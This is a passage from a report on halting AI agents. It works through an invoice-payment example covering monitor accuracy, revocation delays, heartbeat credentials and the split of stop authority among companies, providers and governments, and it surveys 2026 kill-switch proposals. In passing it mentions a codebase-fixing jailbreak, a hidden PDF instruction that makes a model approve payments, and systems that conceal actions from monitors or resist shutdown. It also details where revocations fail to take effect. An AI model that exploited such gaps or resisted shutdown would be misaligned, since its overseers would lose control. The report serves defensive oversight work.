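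These results probably overstate how useful the monitor is, because much of its accuracy may come from identifying the type of task. All 100 traces of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but only 6 of the 157 traces of system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start and ignored the rest would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces (12%), which is almost the same as the monitor's score. The invoice agents do only one type of task, so identifying the type wouldn't help the company.

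The labels are also rough. The rules count it as a violation if an agent sees sensitive data and then irreversibly uses the network, even if it removed the sensitive parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate. They also report that every agent commits a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough, but this follows from their model's assumptions that an agent's exposure to data and tools never decreases and that a violation is permanent.

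Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) had already built a similar monitor, ProbGuard, which also learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. Watching whole sequences is a sound idea, but a company would need many recorded runs of its own agents, including some that went wrong, before it could trust such a monitor to trigger a stop.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose a stop costs *C* whether or not the alarm is true, and prevents harm *H* if it is true. If the probability of misbehaviour is *p*, stopping costs *C* and prevents *pH* of harm on average. It is worthwhile when

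*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

Meteorologists use the same rule to work out when a frost forecast justifies the cost of protecting a crop.

In the invoice system, suppose *C* is £9,000, for late-payment charges and staff time, and *H* is £90,000, the amount the agents pay out in 15 minutes. The threshold is then 10%, so the company should sometimes stop the agents even when it thinks they are probably working properly. If it always stopped them at exactly 10%, nine in ten stops would be wrongful.

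How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose a monitor as accurate as SafetyDrift's checks 1,000 tasks, one of which goes wrong. It will probably catch that one, but it will also raise about 118 false alarms, so each alarm has less than a 1% chance of being correct. That chance reaches 10% only if about 1.4% of tasks go wrong. If a company's agents misbehave less often than that, an alarm justifies a closer look, but it justifies a stop only if there is other evidence, such as a payment to a new account.

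The rule also needs estimates that the company won't have. It may have no idea whether *H* is £20,000 or £500,000. If it considers both equally likely, it should use the average, £260,000, which lowers the threshold to 3.5%. Using the more comfortable figure of £20,000 would raise it to 45%.

The rule works poorly for irreversible harm. The company can absorb a loss of £90,000, but it can't take back customers' bank details once a criminal has them, and no sum of money fully represents a loss that would bankrupt it. An alarm may come too late to prevent such harm, whatever its threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise requiring human approval before high-impact actions. They also advise that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

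The rule also leaves out how false alarms affect the people who receive them. An employee who has investigated nine false alarms will probably be slower to investigate the tenth. Some of the harm from a later true alarm that nobody acts on is therefore due to the earlier false alarms, and *C* does not include it.

A cheaper response allows the company to act at a lower probability of harm. If holding payments to new accounts costs £900 and would prevent the same harm, it is worthwhile at a probability of only 1%, and the company can reserve the full stop for probabilities of at least 10%. Making stops easy to reverse also helps, because a delay in restoring service makes each wrongful stop more expensive and so raises the threshold. For example, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, if an administrator disables a user's account and then enables it again, the email service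 Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the change.

Finally, *H* is only the harm that the stop prevents. If £90,000 would go out over the next 15 minutes but the stop takes half that time to take effect, it prevents £45,000 and the threshold doubles to 20%. A slow stop therefore needs stronger evidence, which usually takes longer to gather.

### How many payments go out first

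The number of harmful actions depends on how fast the system acts and on three delays:

harmful actions = rate × (detection time + decision time + time for the stop to spread) + in-flight actions

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until a person or monitoring system detects the harm. Decision time runs from detection until the order to stop. The in-flight term covers actions not included in the rate, such as payments that an agent scheduled before the stop for release after it.

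Suppose all the invoices are forged, and the company takes 10 minutes to detect the problem and 5 to decide what to do. If it then has to wait for 60-minute tokens to expire, up to 75 minutes pass and the agents send up to 900 payments, worth £450,000. If the gateway instead checks every request and a stop takes effect in 6 seconds, the total delay is 15.1 minutes and the agents send about 181 payments, worth about £90,600. Both totals include payments still waiting in the bank's queue, some of which the company may be able to cancel.

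With the faster stop, detection accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. Cutting the 6 seconds to zero would save another £600, while cutting detection from 10 minutes to 5 would save £30,000. Perez notes that OpenAI took four days to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A faster way to revoke the agents' access would have made little difference to OpenAI during that time.

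An automatic stop removes the decision time and cuts the loss to £60,600. If the company doesn't trust the trigger enough for a full stop, it can have the trigger pause payments while an authorised employee decides. The 5-minute decision then only briefly delays payments to suppliers.

However, the pause also has to stop actions running in parallel. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks, the ready-made software from which developers build orchestrators. Five can pause an action for human approval, but in all five, a parallel action could still go ahead. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This figure depends heavily on the tasks. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear. But the invoice company runs two sub-agents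 in parallel, so one could keep making payments while the other waits for approval. The pause should therefore act at the gateway, where both send their requests. An external gate of this kind that Khan built added about a millisecond to each action.

### How a revocation spreads

The last of the three delays depends on how services check tokens. A service can check a token's signature and expiry time without a network connection, but *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a revoked token can still pass both checks. The service can instead check each request with a central server. A revocation then takes effect at the next request, but every request has to wait for the server's response, and no request can go through if the server is down.

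As a compromise, the issuer can notify services when it revokes access. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation does this for Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its access, Microsoft sends the service an event, and the service starts rejecting the account's unexpired tokens. This is meant to happen almost immediately, but it can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day, so an administrator who needs them to take effect sooner has to revoke the user's sessions directly.

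With these events in place, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours instead of one. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) questions whether this is always an improvement. The longer lifetime is reasonable while the events arrive, but it removes the one-hour expiry as a fallback if they don't. Without the events, the invoice agents could pay out about £10 million before a 28-hour token expired.

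Short-lived tokens need no such events, because access ends unless the issuer renews it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about 5 minutes. The issuer must then renew tokens constantly, and a renewal server outage longer than 5 minutes stops every agent. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

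A time limit also gives poor protection against an agent that speeds up. At ten times its normal rate, the invoice system could make 600 payments before its 5-minute tokens expired. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends limiting credentials by the number of operations. If the agents' tokens together allowed 60 payments, at the usual average of £500 each, at most £30,000 could go out after the company stopped renewing the tokens, however fast the agents worked. The company would also need to cap the value of payments, because a forged invoice could be for far more than £500.

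### Heartbeats

In many systems, an agent sends heartbeats, which are small messages sent at regular intervals, to show that it is running. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent as unreachable if it receives no heartbeat for 2.5 intervals, which allows for one lost message and some network delay. This helps detect crashes, but an agent that has stopped sending heartbeats may still be making payments.

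For a stop, the heartbeat has to travel in the other direction, so that the agent loses its access when the messages cease. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes such a scheme. A parent agent signs a new heartbeat every few seconds. Whenever one of its sub-agents contacts a service, it has to include a recent heartbeat along with its own signature. The service checks both using the parent's public key and its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact a central server. Once the heartbeats cease, the longest that a sub-agent can keep its access is

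maximum accepted age of a heartbeat + interval between heartbeats + clock error.

Deochake gives a worst case of 40 seconds for a stop to take effect when heartbeats are 10 seconds apart. A one-hour token lasts 90 times as long.

The scheme can't detect misbehaviour, and it works only if something stops the parent. If the main invoice agent is paying forged invoices, it will keep sending heartbeats and its sub-agents will keep their access. The company should therefore have a separate supervisory program send the heartbeats. Anyone who steals the signing key can also produce heartbeats indefinitely, so Deochake assumes the key is in secure hardware. The bank would probably not adopt a new protocol for one customer, but the company's own gateway could check the heartbeats before passing payments on.

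The table applies each method to the invoice system, again with 10 minutes to detect the problem and 5 to decide. The 15-minute figure is Microsoft's longest delay, used as an illustration.

| How access ends | Longest time to take effect | Payments sent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens expire | 60 minutes | 900 | £450,000 |
| The issuer notifies services | 15 minutes | 360 | £180,000 |
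| Five-minute tokens expire | 5 minutes | 240 | £120,000 |
| Heartbeats cease | 40 seconds | 188 | £94,000 |
| The gateway checks every request | 6 seconds | 181 | £90,600 |

Most of the benefit comes from getting below 5 minutes. After that, money spent on better detection will usually save more.

### When a revocation has taken effect

The times in the table assume that the order reaches every place that has to enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They built a system with two receivers, each of which passed revocations to its own four gateways, then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still accepted the revocation, stored it and reported success. Its gateways never received it, and 112 of 225 test actions went ahead after the revocation.

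The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of machines. The experiment shows that a success message can be accurate about the receiver but misleading about the whole system. It doesn't show how often such faults happen, because the blocked gateways handled 112 of the actions, which made the result inevitable. In a further test, an agent chose each action after seeing the previous result. With the revocation fully in force, the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls. With the fault, 344 calls got through, and 145 of them changed something.

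The invoice company shouldn't count a stop as complete until every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing payments and the bank has stopped receiving them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, would add a third status, "indeterminate", to "stopped" and "still running". If one gateway doesn't reply, the company doesn't know whether that gateway has stopped, and a longer silence doesn't confirm that it has.

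### Revocation down a chain of sub-agents

When the main invoice agent starts a sub-agent, it passes on some of its own authority. Some kinds of token let it do this offline, by adding restrictions to its token and handing over the result, so the issuer may not know the sub-agent exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revoking authority down such chains of delegation as a largely unsolved problem.

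One remedy is to record each token's parent in the token itself. When a sub-agent requests a payment, the gateway checks the sub-agent's token, then the main agent's, and so on up to the company's original grant. If anyone has revoked one of these tokens, the gateway refuses the payment. The company can therefore stop an agent and all its sub-agents by revoking that agent's token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* notes that the delay from these checks grows with the length of the chain. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, a chain of three tokens adds 60 milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent that pays an invoice every 5 seconds but could matter for one that makes thousands of requests a second.

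Heartbeats can also control a chain of agents, because a sub-agent that stops receiving its parent's heartbeats can no longer prove its authority. Deochake tested this with 49 agents in four levels, and all of them lost access within the predicted time. Deochake works for a security company, SentinelOne, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test.

Cutting off a whole branch can stop too much. Suppose the purchasing and maintenance departments share a sub-agent that checks invoices, and the company revokes only purchasing's authority. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the link between purchasing and the sub-agent. The sub-agent keeps working if it still has a valid link to someone else, and loses its access if it doesn't.

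Zhu and Wang warn that the sub-agent might then use maintenance's authority to finish a payment that purchasing had requested. They therefore require each continuing task to be switched explicitly to an authority that is sufficient without the revoked one. Purchasing's payments can't be switched, so they end. Stopping only purchasing's work is useful when the fault lies with purchasing, but if the sub-agent itself may be faulty, the company should stop it for both departments.

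### When the revocation service is unreachable

Suppose the gateway checks every payment with a central service, and the service stops responding. The gateway could keep using the last response it received. Payments would continue, but a stop order sent through that service couldn't reach the gateway, and nothing would limit the losses until the tokens expired. An attacker who knew the gateway would keep processing payments could cause the outage deliberately.

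Refusing every payment closes that route, but it also stops payments whenever the service is unreachable. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unreachable for almost nine hours a year. If the agents work around the clock, they would miss about 6,300 payments worth £3.15 million in that time. Nearly all of that money would only be late, so the main cost would come from the disruption. Twenty short outages a year, each costing the same £9,000 as a wrongful stop, would cost £180,000. If all the company's other agents use the same service, a single fault would halt them too.

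The *C*/*H* rule can help to choose between the two. Let *p* now be the probability that someone has ordered a stop that the gateway hasn't received. Carrying on through an outage of *g* minutes puts £6,000 × *g* at risk, so refusing is cheaper when

*p* × 6,000*g* > 9,000, or *g* > 1.5/*p*.

If *p* is 1%, the gateway can carry on through an outage of up to two and a half hours. At 10% the limit is 15 minutes, and at 30% it is 5.

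Nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last, so a practical design gives the gateway a fixed grace period, after which it refuses. Five minutes would cover most brief faults and expose at most £30,000. If another trigger has recently fired, *p* is much higher and there should be no grace period. The gateway can apply that exception without the central service if it keeps its own counts of payments and errors.

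The grace period can also vary with the action. *Provable Authority* sets a maximum age for each status check, based partly on the risk of the transaction. In the invoice system, an hour-old check might be recent enough for reading an invoice and a five-minute-old check for paying an established supplier, but paying a new account would always require a new check. During an outage, the agents would have to stop the riskiest work first and could continue the rest until their last check was too old.

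Heartbeats remove the need to reach a central service, but as with any dead man's switch, a harmless network fault also halts payments. Deochake reduces these false refusals by sending heartbeats over several routes and allowing a grace period, and reports that only 0.01% of requests were falsely refused even when the network was losing many messages. The grace period also delays a real stop.

When the service comes back, the gateway should collect every revocation it missed before it lets another payment through. Otherwise, the agents could resume using permissions that the company cancelled during the outage.

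## Who may order a stop: operators, suppliers and governments

The delays calculated for the invoice system included five minutes to decide whether to stop it. This assumes that the employee who spots the forged invoices has the authority to order a stop or can quickly reach someone who does. The ability to stop a system and the authority to do so often belong to different people. For example, a server administrator can kill the agents' processes but has no authority to interrupt payments to suppliers, while the finance director has that authority but may not know how to use the controls.

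Perez separates the ability to order a stop from the authority to do so, the evidence that justifies it, and "epistemic standing", his term for whose knowledge counts in the decision. The clerk who takes a supplier's call about a missing payment may know more about the fraud than anyone else in the company, but that knowledge is wasted if only an engineer's alarm can lead to a stop.

### Three ways to allocate authority

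Anyone present may press an escalator's emergency stop button. This works because people can see the hazard and recognise it without expertise, and pressing the button is usually safe. It does lead to an occasional needless stop.

An oil refinery is harder to stop safely, so California divides the authority. In August 2012, a corroded pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. The unit kept running while a crew looked for the source, and then the pipe ruptured. The vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees before it caught fire, and about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. Under the state's refinery safety rule, which took effect in 2017, any employee or contractor may recommend that the operator in charge shut down a unit because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator, who knows how to carry out a shutdown, may then order a partial or complete one.

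The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill now before Congress, would give only the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a company to halt an AI system. The secretary would act through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Limiting this power to one official suits an order that could interrupt thousands of businesses, but the process is slow.

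A wrongful full stop costs the invoice company about £9,000. If only the finance director may order one, and it takes ten minutes to reach her, a real fraud can cost an extra £60,000. Restricting the authority to her therefore saves money only if letting others order stops would cause more than six extra wrongful stops for every real fraud caught ten minutes earlier.

The company can also let more people order a stop that costs less. Holding payments to new accounts costs only about £900, so any employee who handles invoices could be allowed to do it. The operator on duty could order a full stop without asking a manager. A thief with a clerk's login could then order the hold but not the full stop.

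### When people don't use the authority they have

In the fatal escalator accident near Boston described earlier, every rider who passed the man had the authority to stop the machine, but none did. At least some were willing to help, since two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on, according to press reports that Perez cites. One death is little evidence of how often this happens, and Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

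Training and a clear rule don't solve the problem either. Airlines set limits on an aircraft's speed, height and configuration as it approaches the runway. If the aircraft is outside those limits at a set height, the approach is unstable and the crew is supposed to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that studies aviation safety, found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. In the other 97%, the pilots had the controls, the authority to go around and usually an explicit instruction to do so.

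Most of those aircraft land safely, which is probably much of the reason. Each safe landing makes the rule look stricter than necessary, while a go-around immediately uses more fuel, delays the flight and prompts questions from passengers. The invoice company's staff could fall into the same habit after a run of false alarms.

Chevron's employees also had authority to stop unsafe work before the 2012 fire. All three cases show that a company can't assume people will use a stop because a policy allows it. The company has to make the stop easy to find and safe for the person who orders it, and check whether people use it.

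### Making the authority usable

The riders in Boston had to realize that a man's distress was a reason to press a button they had probably never used. At the invoice company, the people most likely to notice a fraud are looking at an invoice or talking to a supplier, and may never open the engineers' dashboard. The control should therefore be on the screen where they work, with a label such as "Hold payments to new accounts". The duty operator's phone number should be next to it, because some warnings will come from people who have no login.

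Employees also need to know what will happen to them if they are wrong. At the 10% threshold worked out earlier, nine in ten justified stops turn out to be wrongful, so a manager who reprimands people for wrongful stops is punishing them for following the policy. The company should promise in writing not to discipline anyone who orders a stop because they honestly believe there is a problem. This wouldn't protect an employee who stopped payments to spite a colleague, and the gateway's log would show who gave the order. California's refinery rule goes further in one respect by requiring employers to let workers report hazards anonymously.

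Employees can easily forget a written promise when a supplier is shouting at them over the phone. They will learn more from how managers treat the first person who makes a costly mistake.

The operator on duty will sometimes be unavailable. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned blog post, recommends naming a decision-maker and a deputy for each level of escalation. The invoice company also needs to set how long an alarm waits for the operator before going to the deputy. If each has two minutes to respond, the company could pay out up to £24,000 before it knows that neither will answer. The gateway could avoid most of that loss by holding payments to new accounts as soon as it sends the alarm, or by pausing all payments if nobody responds.

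The authority to restart the agents should be assigned differently from the authority to stop them. If the sales manager, who wants a supplier paid today, can restart the agents on his own, he can overrule the clerk who stopped them. The company could let one person order a stop but require two to approve a restart, one from finance and one from the engineering team, neither of whom is responsible for the delayed payments. Both approvers need deputies, because a stop that lasts all weekend when nobody can approve the restart makes the next employee more reluctant to order one.

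Finally, the company should use the gateway's records to count how often a trigger fired and nobody acted. Airlines can similarly find unstable approaches in recorded flight data even when the crew reports nothing. If the staff let 97% of alarms pass, either the triggers are too sensitive or the staff are too reluctant to act, and the company should find out which before a real fraud occurs.

### What the provider and the deployer can each judge

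The provider of a model and the company that deploys it see different evidence. The provider may notice the same misuse across hundreds of customers, or learn of a fault in the model itself. A deployer whose agents process invoices can tell whether a supplier is real. Each should therefore have authority to stop the part of the system it can judge, without the other's permission. The deployer shouldn't have to convince the provider that an invoice is forged before halting its own agents.

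A wrongful stop by a provider, however, costs much more. If 1,000 customers each lose £9,000, withdrawing a model by mistake costs £9 million. Under the *C*/*H* rule, the provider therefore needs either strong evidence or a very large potential harm to withdraw the model from everyone, and it should prefer a narrower stop when one is available.

The contract between the two should specify what may lead the provider to suspend the service, how it will notify the deployer, and whom the deployer can call at night, because these points are awkward to negotiate during an incident. The deployer also has to tell the provider about problems it finds. If the invoice company discovers that a hidden instruction in a PDF makes the model approve any payment, other customers are exposed to the same trick, and only the provider can warn them all.

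### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also order a provider to stop. Perez explains that the two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026 were versions of one system. Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

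Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order that restricts foreign access to sensitive technology. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available.

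Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and the government has not published the evidence that would let outsiders check these claims.

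The order covered only some users but ended access for all of them. Anthropic's statement gives compliance as the reason and doesn't explain why it couldn't block only foreign nationals. According to Perez, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. This is plausible, because a provider usually knows an account's payment details and approximate location, neither of which establishes citizenship. Sorting users is even harder with a business account. If the invoice company employs people of six nationalities, its provider sees only one account making requests.

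Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that developers and their customers need to consider whether to have controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks would allow a narrower stop next time, but they would require companies to collect identity documents from millions of people for an order that may never come. Providers also can't predict whether the next order will single out a nationality, an industry or a type of request.

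The suspension lasted almost three weeks, until Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 globally on 1 July.

### When the provider stops the service

A deployer whose provider receives such an order may have very little warning. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable, and its customers would have had less.

If the invoice company's model disappeared, its agents would stop deciding on new payments, but up to 720 invoices an hour would keep arriving. At five minutes per invoice, handling that many would take 60 clerks. The company therefore needs a list of the payments that can't wait, such as those to the electricity supplier and to small firms that would struggle without the money, because it can't plan to process everything by hand. Many of the other payments could wait three weeks if their terms allow 30 days, as long as somebody can tell which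 is which without the agents.

The company could also keep a second model ready. An older model from the same provider would have been enough in June 2026, since the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, but the company would need a model from another provider if the first provider's whole service stopped. The company should test either replacement beforehand on real and forged invoices, because it may misread documents the first model handled well. It can then start the replacement at one payment a minute.

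Switching to the replacement model should require a person's approval. It is reasonable to switch if the provider has withdrawn the original model because of a legal order unrelated to invoices. But if the provider has suspended the company's account because somebody has taken over the agents, switching would give the attacker a new model to work with. The software that detects the loss of service can't reliably tell these cases apart.

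A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids this dependence, but it has to watch for the provider's warnings of dangerous faults and act on them itself.

Whichever option it chooses, the company needs its own copies of the agents' instructions, records and unfinished work, in a form that another model or a clerk can use.

### What the law already requires

The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers different responsibilities for stopping high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

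Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend use, and to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to think that a system used according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Stopping then depends less on individual courage than it would under a rule that only permits it, though judging by the go-around figures, a duty alone probably won't make people act.

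None of these duties apply yet. The EU has postponed those for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even then, they probably won't cover the invoice agent, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

In the United States, the most general text is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Item Manage 2.4 calls for organisations to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. Organisations should also assign responsibility for doing so and make sure that people understand it. The item sets no time limit and requires no test, so an organisation could meet it with either a serious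 stop procedure or a paragraph in a manual.

Of the forty instruments Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when operation may resume. South Korea's law on digital services, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" but leaves open most of the questions an engineer would ask.

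No US federal law creates a general power to halt an AI system. An executive order from early June 2026 recognised the risks of advanced models and agents. By Perez's account, it didn't specify who may order a halt, so it gave no legal basis for the order to Anthropic a week later. The UK government has rejected a shutdown power, although its cyber security centre advises organisations to make sure they can halt their agents immediately.

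### Who would hold the switch under the new proposals

American legislators disagree about whether the company or the government should decide when to stop an AI model. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the request and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay.

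The House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government order a stop but leave the company to carry it out. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would have no direct access to a developer's servers. The bill's limited scope partly answers objections like Paul's. It covers only systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A firm that makes prescription software would rarely qualify, but if it had built that software on a covered model, it would still lose the model if the government ordered it shut down.

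The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. In the text of the US House of Representatives bill, these incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
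- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

An order could therefore come before anyone is hurt if the system has already evaded its monitors. But the bill might not cover either of the two events that did most to create interest in a shutdown power in 2026. The June jailbreak would probably not have qualified, because it was a user who got past the safeguards, and no damage was reported. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents within structured testing, and that the attack began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

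After an order, the company would have to notify operators and users where practicable, explain how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Few companies would choose to defy an order while they appealed, because defying it could cost up to $20 million a day, and a company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system.

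California has considered a third arrangement. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down fully. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea for study but didn't itself require companies to install anything (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). One question it set for a group of experts was how an independent organisation could keep verifying that a switch works (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

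The resulting recommendations, published in November, go further than the 2024 bill. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain a grave danger, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Developers would prepare their protocols together with cloud companies, and independent testers would regularly check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

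UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that, to issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. An order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it.

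| Measure | Who decides on a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The deployer, using a means of stopping that the provider builds in | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| NIST framework, Manage 2.4 | Whoever the organisation makes responsible | Voluntary |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that develops the system | Not passed; the attempt to fast-track it failed in September |
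| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the company carrying out the order | In a House committee on 26 November |
| California's recommendations | The developer first, then the state | Not binding; they need legislation |

Members of Congress also released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, which would create emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the House bill, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary. In California, the governor-elect has said he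 will work with the legislature on the recommendations.

### Whether governments should have the power

A company that runs a dangerous system bears the full cost of stopping it but only part of the harm if the system keeps running. It may also lose customers to a rival that keeps its own system running. Government power to order a stop would correct for both problems, since an order can bind every company at once and officials may have intelligence that no company has. An order can also protect a company that wants to stop but fears its customers will sue.

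The June episode adds the practical argument that governments will evidently try to stop AI systems whether or not a law sets out how. The government had no statute written for the purpose, so it used export controls, which are designed to govern who receives a technology, not how a running system behaves. Perez notes that OpenAI likewise delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although its agreement with the government was voluntary. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as further evidence that the United States needs a more stable system of regulation. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

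The main argument against such a power is that officials could abuse it, ordering a shutdown to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help a competitor. Nothing published about the June order shows that this happened, but the directive is unpublished and its evidence is secret, so outsiders couldn't have told a justified order from an abusive one. Even an honest official may order a shutdown too readily, because the public will blame the official for a disaster but may never notice the benefits lost to a needless shutdown. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

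Attackers can also exploit a shutdown power. If a letter can remove a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, a convincing forgery might do the same. Providers should agree beforehand on how they will verify an order, such as by checking a digital signature and calling a known official. The House bill keeps the controls in the company's hands, so an attacker who broke into a government network couldn't switch off the models directly. But verification doesn't help if the attacker provokes a genuine order. If the June standard had become normal, a hostile state that discovered a jailbreak could have disabled an American company's best model by making sure that officials heard about it.

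These dangers justify limiting the power, but they don't show that governments would do less damage by improvising. A statute can require a defined trigger, the mildest sufficient measure, disclosure of the evidence to the company, quick court review and an expiry date that the government can extend only by renewing the order. Neither American proposal has all of these. The House bill has the more precise triggers but no rule for when an order ends. California's recommendations cover the end of an order and milder measures but rely on officials to judge what counts as compelling evidence.

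No such law would reach every copy of a model. Al Bayan reports that California's experts acknowledged that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. Perez proposes emergency authority over infrastructure, which could reach some of those copies through the companies that host them, but not copies in an uncooperative country.

Government orders would also come too late for most ordinary failures. The invoice agents, for example, could pay out £8.64 million in 24 hours, while the House bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. California's recommendations would shorten the state's existing 15-day limit to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent.

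## Why organisations deploy AI without planning its shutdown controls

Organisations therefore depend on their own controls for ordinary failures, but nobody has counted how many deploy agents without a way to stop them. The closest evidence comes from a catalogue of past incidents, developers' public documents and a survey by a security software vendor.

### How often harmful systems keep running

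Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. In version 2 of the study, dated October 2026, two language models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez then excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these (80%).

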